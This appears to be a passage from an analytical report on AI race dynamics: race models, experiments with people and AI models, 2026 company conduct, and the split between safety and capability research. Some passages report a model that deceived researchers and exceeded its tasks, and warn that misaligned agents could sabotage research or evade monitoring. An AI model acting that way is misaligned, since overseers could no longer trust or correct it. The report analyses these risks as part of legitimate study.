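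*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR estimates that the pace has doubled, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This is evidence of faster research only at Anthropic, but its rivals may be speeding up too.

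A lead could be growing even if the delay in months stays the same, because when progress speeds up, the same delay covers a larger difference in capability. A growing lead could also fail to show in public scores, which leave out unreleased models. Parekh reports that OpenAI has one that predicts text better than any model it has released.

### Sharing the prize with runners-up

If every loser gets half as much as the winner, enmity (e) in the 2013 model falls from 1 to 0.5. For five teams with no information and μ = 2, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives

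$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}=\frac{2}{1\times5}=0.4\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2}{0.5\times5}=0.8.$$

Safety doubles, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent. Here the market produces this effect, and a windfall clause would achieve something similar by contract.

But sharing the prize with only one runner-up doesn't raise safety. Suppose second place is worth half the prize and the other three teams get nothing. (This extension of the model, like the one with several AIs below, is not in the original paper.) A small safety cut of ε gives a team a chance of ε/μ of moving from second to first and an equal chance of moving from third to second. Each move gains it half the prize. Together these chances are worth as much as a chance of ε/μ of winning a single prize, so safety stays at 0.4. Only the difference between the payoffs for first and last place matters. Five companies competing for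 two profitable places may therefore be no more careful than five competing for one.

Shared prizes may also attract more competitors. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) find that only the most competitive teams enter a winner-takes-all race. If sharing the prize brought in five more teams, and every loser still got half as much as the winner, safety would fall from 0.8 back to 0.4.

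With several winners there would also be several powerful AIs, any of which could cause a disaster. Suppose all five teams deploy, and one failure ruins everyone. A losing team now has its own share to protect, so the equilibrium becomes

$$s=\frac{\mu\,(1-e+e/n)}{e},$$

with a maximum of 1. At e = 1, each team chooses 0.4, and the chance that at least one AI fails is 99 percent. At e = 0.8, each chooses 0.9 and the risk is 41 percent. At e = 0.5, all five are completely safe. Sharing the prize therefore does more good when losers can also cause disasters.

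### Profits that continue

A developer can gain from being ahead even if nobody ever wins. Suppose its business is worth B, and skipping a precaution would give it a lead worth a further G but bring a probability p of a disaster that ends the business. Skipping the precaution pays if (1 − p)(B + G) is more than B, which means

$$p<\frac{G}{B+G}.$$

For example, suppose the developer earns 1 a month indefinitely and discounts future profits at 1 percent a month, so B is 100. A lead adds 0.5 a month while it lasts.

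| How long the lead lasts | Value of the lead (G) | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| 9 months | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| Forever | 50 | 33.3% |

A developer will accept much less risk when rivals can copy it quickly, but it will still accept some risk for any profitable lead. Each new model also brings another chance to get ahead. A developer that released three models a year and took a 1.9 percent risk of disaster with each would have a 44 percent chance of causing one within ten years. This example leaves out the profits a developer loses when a rival gets ahead, and those losses would give it another reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also has no finish line, firms race too when the hazard is low enough.

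### Races that repeat

If developers expect to compete again, they can punish carelessness in later races. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two careful developers get 50 each, a lone fast one gets 72, and two fast ones get 32 each. Suppose that after each race there is a probability w of another, unless a catastrophe has ended the competition. Both developers start out careful, but if either is ever fast, both are fast from then on. Staying careful pays if

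$$\frac{50}{1-w}\ \ge\ 72+0.8w\,\frac{32}{1-0.64w}.$$

The right side is the 72 the developer gets from going fast now, plus what it expects to get from later races in which both developers go fast. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.8 with one fast developer and 0.64 with two.

The condition holds if another race is at least about 42 percent likely. Repeated races can therefore sustain safety without a regulator, if developers can see whether their rivals were careful. They don't guarantee safety, because always choosing speed is still an equilibrium.

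The long races in Han and colleagues' model are not repeated in this sense, because their many rounds lead to a single final prize.

### When developers believe in a finish line

A developer's choices depend on what it believes the stakes are. Suppose another race is 90 percent likely, but both developers think it is only 30 percent likely. Both will choose to go fast, although they could have sustained safety if they had known the true probability.

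Correcting one developer's belief may achieve little. Suppose each of the five teams in the 2013 model would get half the prize if it lost, but believes it would get nothing. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team learns the truth, it raises its level only to 0.57, because a careless rival's victory is still worth little to it. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 58 percent, whereas it would fall to 20 percent if all five teams learned the truth.

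In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk could start a race, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. The Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that in military AI "speed wins".

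*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it far from clear that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest that it is racing, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some highly capable chips. But China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

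Companies may have more reason to believe in a finish line, since their own research is speeding up. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right that the resulting lead would be temporary, developers who expect it to be permanent will take more risks to get it.

### Which results survive?

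Developers still ignore the harm they might do to others, because others bear that loss however the competition ends. They are also still less careful when the difference between winning and losing is larger.

Tan finds that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy, but this result is less robust because it requires the first deployment to end the race. In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters, an assumption that also fails when several developers deploy powerful systems.

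A single-prize model may still describe the end of AI development better than it describes the present. While leads last only months, developers can expect to compete again. As they get closer to automating research, they may think it more likely that the current race is the last. If so, the threat of punishment in later races will restrain them less.

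## Do people, AI models and companies behave as race models predict?

In most race models, developers know the payoffs and choose the option that is best for them. Real developers may misjudge the odds, copy their rivals or act on principle. Researchers have paid people to play a simple AI race, given the same game to AI models, and watched experts play the roles of companies and governments in a longer race. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 also provides real-world evidence.

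### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, and paired them as rival technology companies. 340 people finished. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

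The winner could then lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser always kept its small earnings.

Unsafe is tempting even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, because a player needs to be only half a step ahead to win the whole prize. Any lead was also enough in the 2013 model. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival that never does, wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk and can expect to earn about 99.

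People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher risk. People's willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice among lotteries, didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that people respond to risk, because about 69 percent of that group was South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is also not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

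The rival's last move predicted choices better. According to the regressions, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. Some of this increase may come from pairs in which both players happened to favor Unsafe. A regression that gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play implies roughly 60 percent. Players who opened with Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it later, but this could be chance.

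The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind was somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was level (57 percent against 50), but the difference is barely statistically significant. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates suggest the opposite, with the player behind choosing Unsafe about 45 percent of the time. Players also get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose it anyway. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that players copy a rival's risks than that they take more risks when they fall behind, as Stafford and colleagues' theory predicts.

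Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A setback harmed only the player who had it, so the experiment didn't test models in which a catastrophe harms everyone. People may also take more risks when £2 is at stake than when a company is.

### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People chose it 56 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

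The table shows the percentage of the time that players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. It leaves out AI models without a published breakdown, and the human figures exclude the first round. The first row is the prediction of an evolutionary model in which players copy whoever is earning more.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
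| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Neither people nor these AI models show the sudden switch to safety that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the human data only by assuming that players have only a weak tendency to copy successful players and often experiment.

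Claude Opus 5 did switch, but at a lower risk. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, and its average Unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it almost never did at 60 percent either. At each risk level, it favored the better of the two fixed policies for a pair that can trust each other. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. However, Claude was playing against a copy of itself, and a player that always chooses Safe loses to any rival that takes one Unsafe step.

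The AI models were also less varied than people. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. All of Claude Opus 5's games fit one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fit one of three. GPT-5.4-nano was more erratic, and about half its games fit none of the eleven. Its average was almost the same as the human one, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did, was a poor predictor of what the model did.

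GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played in groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time. These results don't test the theories about the number of competitors, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

### If AI models advise developers

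Pham and colleagues told AI models to act for executives with different appetites for risk. Models chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when the executive was described as the boldest rather than the most cautious. A developer under pressure that asked a model how fast to go could therefore get a less cautious answer by changing one sentence of its instructions.

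The adviser might also misunderstand the situation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the game's rules, but only 37 percent of questions about the current state of a race and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. Telling the same game as a different story raised Qwen's share of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. Pham and colleagues ran these checks only on Qwen, and stronger models would probably do better. Most of the seven models in the main comparison are small, cheap versions, so newer and larger ones may play differently.

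If rival developers all consulted the same AI model, their choices could become more alike. That might help them hold back together, as two copies of Claude Opus 5 did when the risk was high, but it could equally lead them all to rush at once.

### Experts playing companies and governments

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which two teams act as governments and two as technology companies in a race to build very powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives accounts by three people who ran the game of 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. In at least ten of these sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

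No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Players acting as companies spent time convincing governments that AI safety mattered, but put most of their own research into capability and turned to safety near the end. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When the organizers secretly asked each team whether it would comply, at least one usually defected. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, an option that most race models leave out.

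This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but the game's creators designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams have victory conditions, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. The organizers roll dice to decide whether the AI is safe, and the only consequence of a catastrophe for the players is an unhappy ending.

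The evidence also comes from the recollections of people who helped design the game, supported by written records of 17 of the 43 sessions. Players who played China's government tended to prioritize safety, but most players came from the United States and Europe, so this reflects their expectations of China more than China itself. The sessions are better evidence of how informed people behave when they believe a race has a finish line than of whether AI development has one.

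### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its commitment to pause if safety fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would not help, as we would expect from a player in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a coordination game if that player expects the others to race. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, as voluntary, and it issued three new versions between late April and early July. Frequent revisions may make a policy stricter or looser, but they show how easily a company can change such a promise.

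Some employees thought that the pressure had gone too far. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports wrote in October. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but those who are satisfied with their company's safety work rarely make the news. A resignation also doesn't show whether competition caused the problem.

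There is evidence of restraint from the same months. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

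This doesn't refute the race models, most of which predict that competitors take too few precautions rather than none. The decision also made commercial sense, because customers notice failures like those the model showed in tests. It had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

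Claude Mythos Preview is harder for race models to explain, because the danger came from its skill at finding flaws in software, which customers would pay for. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He was defending his own company, but four months is a long delay when rivals are only a few months behind.

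Anthropic went further on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down alone. But a company that stops general releases can keep training new models and using them in its own research. If automated research decides the race, Anthropic may lose sales without falling far behind its rivals. The pause would also hide more of its progress from them, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

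Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation, so Anthropic may be accepting a temporary disadvantage in the hope of a rule that binds everyone. He argues that the risk from building AI depends on what developers choose to do and is not fixed. Race models also make risk depend on developers' choices, but they treat those choices as partly a response to competitors.

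Nobody can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would have behaved without rivals. Anthropic might have kept its February commitment, or dropped it for other reasons.

### Data that would test the predictions

Further experiments could address several of these gaps cheaply. Having one group play without a rival would show how much risk-taking comes from competition. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of falling behind from the habits of people who tend to fall behind. Researchers could also make setbacks harm both players and vary the size of the loss, to test Tan's claim that a larger shared loss makes no difference to rivals who expect each other to proceed.

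The most useful data on companies would be records, for each new AI model, of how long safety testing lasted, how much computing power went into safety, which requirements managers waived, and how far ahead of its rivals the company believed it was. Researchers could then compare decisions before and after a rival's unexpected release. The same records could test whether a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks, as the 2013 race model with public capabilities predicts, and whether a hostile laggard that catches up can become more careful, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts.

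Anthropic's pause is also a chance to see how rivals respond when one company holds back. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down only partly. Outsiders can't see how companies divide their computing power, but evaluators working inside the companies could record it and, if allowed, publish the figures. Even then, the evidence would build up slowly. Five companies that each released four major models a year would provide only 20 cases a year, and those cases would not be independent, because each company times its releases partly in response to the others.

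## What do the models imply for dividing automated research labor?

A developer that depends on human researchers can't quickly change how it divides their work. An expert in training methods may need months to become useful in safety research, and recruiting takes longer. AI agents can switch between the two fields almost at once, and a developer with spare chips can run more of them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Gan quotes the company's filing for a stock market listing, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses.

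Agents need chips to run, and more chips for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI progress. An agent on a safety project still uses chips that could have gone to capability research or to customers. So we can't infer from the falling cost of research how a developer will divide it. That depends on how much additional work would improve safety and how much it would improve capability.

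### Does cheaper research make AI safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what competing developers do when compute becomes cheaper. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends an amount X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets

$$p=BX_p^{\beta},\qquad S=AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

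Here p is the performance of a developer's AI, and S is the odds that the AI doesn't cause a disaster. An S of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. Its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer loses d. In the base case, developers that lose the race can also cause a disaster.

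The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling compute doubles the result. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer uses c times as much of it for both purposes. The odds of safety are then multiplied by

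$$c^{\,\alpha-\theta\beta},$$

which is above 1 only if θ is below α/β. Developers may also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find, by solving for the equilibrium numerically, that the condition stays the same when the developers are identical. Cheaper compute makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it.

The table shows what happens to two identical developers when the price of compute falls by three-quarters. The results come from the equations above, using invented values (α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1, with a starting price of 1). Only the changes within each row matter, because changing θ also changes the starting point.

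| θ | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after | Safety's share of compute before | Safety's share of compute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 22.3% | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 12.4% | 40% | 48% |

When the price falls, the share of compute that developers devote to safety moves in the opposite direction from safety. If θ is 1.5, the share rises, but not enough to keep up with performance, so safety falls. If θ is 0.5, safety becomes so much easier to produce that developers are safer even with a smaller share. A developer that announces a growing safety share may therefore be getting less safe.

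Nobody knows which row describes AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly as they grew, which they treat as a case where cheaper compute could improve safety. But declining harmful requests is much easier than keeping a superhuman AI under control, so the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes.

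Applying this model to automated research is an inference, since Jensen and colleagues vary the price of compute and not the quality of AI researchers. If automation makes both kinds of research cheaper by the same factor, it works like a fall in the price of compute. If it helps them unequally, the difference matters too. Suppose automation gives a developer ten times as much effective labor for capability but only four times as much for safety, perhaps because benchmarks can grade capability work automatically. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, and no change in how the developer divides its compute, the odds of safety are multiplied by

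$$\sqrt{4/10}\approx 0.63.$$

An AI that had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster would then have a 15 percent chance, even though the developer was doing four times as much safety work.

### Giving one developer cheaper labor

Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely because rivals can no longer compete, so the favored developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close and the favored developer mostly buys more performance. The benefit of a large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would keep spending on performance even after its rivals had fallen away.

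When θ is fairly high and one developer is already twice as productive as its rival at raising performance, halving the leader's price of compute is safer than halving the laggard's. Subsidizing the leader reduces the competitive pressure on it, whereas subsidizing the laggard would narrow the gap. At still higher values of θ, subsidizing neither is best. When θ is low and losers can cause disasters, helping the leader is worse, because the laggard cuts its safety work to keep up.

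Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more careful developer reliably improves safety only when the developers disagree greatly about how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidizing a developer that is slightly more careful often makes a disaster more likely, because its rival takes more risks to catch up. If one developer is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidizing its rival is often safer, because the careful developer won't cut as many corners in response.

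A developer whose agents are much better than anyone else's has an advantage similar to a subsidy. By the same reasoning, a huge lead in automated research might make that developer more careful, while a modest lead might make the race more dangerous. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, concludes that changing prices is not a very promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

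### How much does extra labor speed up safety research?

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers how a regulator should divide one lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers during the takeoff period. If safety research gets a share s instead of the usual 5 percent, the lab gains safety knowledge at a speed of

$$y(s)=0.5+0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

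relative to full speed. The first half represents what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models that customers already use. The other half has diminishing returns.

Raising safety's share from 5 to 20 percent raises y from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so quadrupling the share speeds up learning by half. To double the original speed, the lab would need to spend 45 percent of its compute on safety. If it spent all of its compute on safety, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast as it did at 5 percent.

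Capability research also has diminishing returns, so moving the first few agents to safety slows it only a little. If a lab at full speed moves one percentage point of its compute from capability to safety, safety learning speeds up by 4.8 percent and capability research slows by 1 percent. After the lab has moved 15 points, moving one more speeds up safety learning by only 1.6 percent and slows capability research by 1.4 percent. These figures follow from Gan's assumption of square-root returns, and nobody has measured the real returns to safety research.

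### Which work should shrink to make room?

A lab that wants to raise safety's share of its compute from 5 to 20 percent can take the compute from capability research or from customers. If it takes it from capability research, its takeoff period lasts about 20 months instead of 18. The danger of having the final model in use is then 65 percent lower than it would be at full speed, because the lab has learned faster and for longer. But the lab is also exposed to each earlier model for longer. If it takes the compute from customers, capability stays on schedule and the danger at the end is 54 percent lower.

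The best safety share depends on how much society is willing to give up for it, which Gan measures as the percentage of the value of AI services during the takeoff period that customers lose. In the table's first three columns of results, capability research stays at 50 percent of compute, so all the extra compute for safety comes out of the customers' share. In the last column, the regulator can also slow capability research, on the assumption that customers can use nearly all the compute once the takeoff period ends. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

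| Services given up | Safety share, if constant | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, best timing | Best timing, capability may also slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

Safety work is best done early. Under the schedule that requires the smallest sacrifice, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and is back to 5 percent by halfway to the final capability level. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and early compute is worth less to customers because the models are still fairly weak. The schedule moves about 30 percent of the lab's effort out of safety research within roughly 15 months, which agents could do but human staff could hardly manage.

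Slowing capability research becomes more worthwhile as the sacrifice grows, because each further cut in what customers receive hurts them more. It is also more worthwhile if capability research already takes most of the compute. Gan finds that if the share is above 64 percent, a developer adding safety loses less by slowing capability research than by cutting what customers receive, even at the smallest sacrifice in the table. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research may be below 64 percent.

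All of these results describe what a regulator should choose. The modeled lab has no aims of its own and no rivals that respond to it, so the results don't predict what a competing developer would do.

### What if nobody knows how well safety research works?

A regulator may have to fix the division of labor before learning how productive safety research is. Gan tests fixed rules in 13 scenarios, in which safety research is weaker or stronger than expected, gives less protection against later models, or also advances capability. In the ten scenarios where safety research doesn't advance capability, the rule chosen in advance keeps the chance of catastrophe within 0.3 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve with a constant division.

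So uncertainty about how productive safety research is barely changes the best division here, though it greatly changes how much that division reduces the risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, full speed carries a 98 percent chance of catastrophe, and the best rule at the smallest sacrifice lowers it only to 97 percent. Overlooking that safety work can also advance capability causes a larger error, of up to 5.9 points at that sacrifice. Those advances make up for part of the delay and loss of services, so a regulator who knew about them could require more safety research for the same sacrifice.

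Uncertainty about the returns to safety research matters much more if a regulator promises to limit both hazard and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who promises to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month and to delay no stage of capability by more than a year. In its scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit without any safety knowledge, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. Even with all the lab's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no division of labor can keep both promises.

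The lab can come close to that limit by spending the whole first year on safety. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original capability path, a year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety. The lab keeps both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which no company would choose.

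Starting with safety is best if early knowledge keeps its value, but the AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in the takeoff period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can partly reconcile these views. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a year-long safety pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Starting then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting at once. If only one of these changes happens, it is still best to start at or near the beginning.

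### Proposals and company plans

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a 25 percent minimum for safety research. By Gan's formula, safety learning would be about 1.6 times as fast at 25 percent as at 5 percent. The project would start the minimum at 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively used it all for capability, and raise it if the published work turned out to improve safety. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety groups. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real systems.

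Another of its options would limit the quality of the labor instead of dividing it. Companies would be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals, and it would slow progress most if automated research turned out to be very powerful. It would also weaken safety research unless the rule exempted that work, and companies could then try to pass off capability work as safety research.

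Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work and then hands research over to AI, perhaps in a "janky" way. Plan D assumes little support within the company, and a small team has to work with limited compute.

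Gan's numbers give a rough idea of what the time in Plan C could achieve. If the leader put all its compute into safety, it would lower the hazard at every later stage by 38 percent after two months, or by 88 percent after nine. If safety research were half as productive, the reductions would be 21 and 65 percent. A team like the one in Plan D might have as many good ideas, but it couldn't test them as quickly.

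Company plans are clearer about how much research to automate than about what the research should be for. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 they will be able to run AI research without human involvement. At Anthropic, AI led 26 percent of research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still make the most important decisions at these companies.

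If companies delegate those decisions too, agents will decide how to divide the labor. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent in that position could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or steer the company toward AI designs that are harder for people to monitor. A company could then nominally meet a 25 percent safety requirement but learn very little from the research.

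### When would a racing developer move labor to safety?

The model from Jensen and colleagues can show what a competing developer would do. Let q be its chance of winning. Combining the conditions for its best choice of safety and performance work gives

$$\frac{X_s}{X_p}=\frac{\alpha\,(q+d)}{\beta\,\bigl[(1+S)\,q(1-q)-\theta(q+d)\bigr]}.$$

The numerator reflects what the developer would lose in a disaster, which is its expected prize plus the harm it would suffer. The term q(1 − q) measures how much a small gain in performance raises the developer's chance of winning. This effect is largest in an even race and approaches zero as victory becomes certain.

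A developer with a secure lead can therefore put more of its labor into safety. Suppose α = β, θ = 0 and d = 1, and the developer's best plan makes its own AI 90 percent likely to be safe. It then puts 38 percent of its compute into safety if it has a 50 percent chance of winning, 68 percent if it has a 90 percent chance, and 95 percent if it has a 99 percent chance. The lead must be secure against theft as well as honest competition, and the leader must believe that it is. A company that has a three-month lead but expects one good idea to erase it would behave more like a company in an even race.

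Under a binding common rule, however, that lets every developer use only 5 percent of its compute for capability research, a developer doesn't fall behind by moving the rest of its agents to other work. But it could use them all to serve customers and earn more money, so the AI Futures Project combines its limit on capability research with a minimum for safety. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from OpenAI, also argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic processes should settle it.

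A racing developer would also move some agents from safety back to performance if safety research became much more productive, for instance because agents learned to find hidden goals in other models. In the formula, a higher α makes each unit of safety work more valuable, but as the AI becomes safer, S rises and further safety work is worth less to the developer. The developer would therefore use part of the improvement to gain performance rather than safety, which is another form of risk compensation.

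Developers have a reason to invest in alignment that helps sell their products, even without an agreement between them or a lead over competitors, but this covers only the failures that buyers notice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers are. It also warns that governments may find it hard to manage the risks when companies use AI internally. When a developer uses agents internally to do AI research, no outside customer can demand that they be safe, and the developer itself is in a hurry.

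Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be negative in markets where only safe products perform well, such as self-driving cars. A negative θ means that work on performance makes the AI safer as a side effect, which gives a developer less reason to do separate safety work. This doesn't quite describe the case where alignment attracts customers, because the developer then has more reason to do safety work.

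### Work that more agents can't speed up

Some safety research may need more human checking than capability research does, so automation could speed it up less even if agents were equally good at both. Suppose, as an invented example, that checking by people takes up 20 percent of the time in a safety project but only 5 percent in a capability project. Agents that do everything else ten times as fast would speed up the safety project 3.6-fold and the capability project 6.9-fold. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't speed up the safety project more than fivefold.

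Human review of agents' work is already scarce. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. A company could avoid waiting for human reviewers by letting agents check one another. That would appear to speed up safety research, but agents that share a flaw may all miss it.

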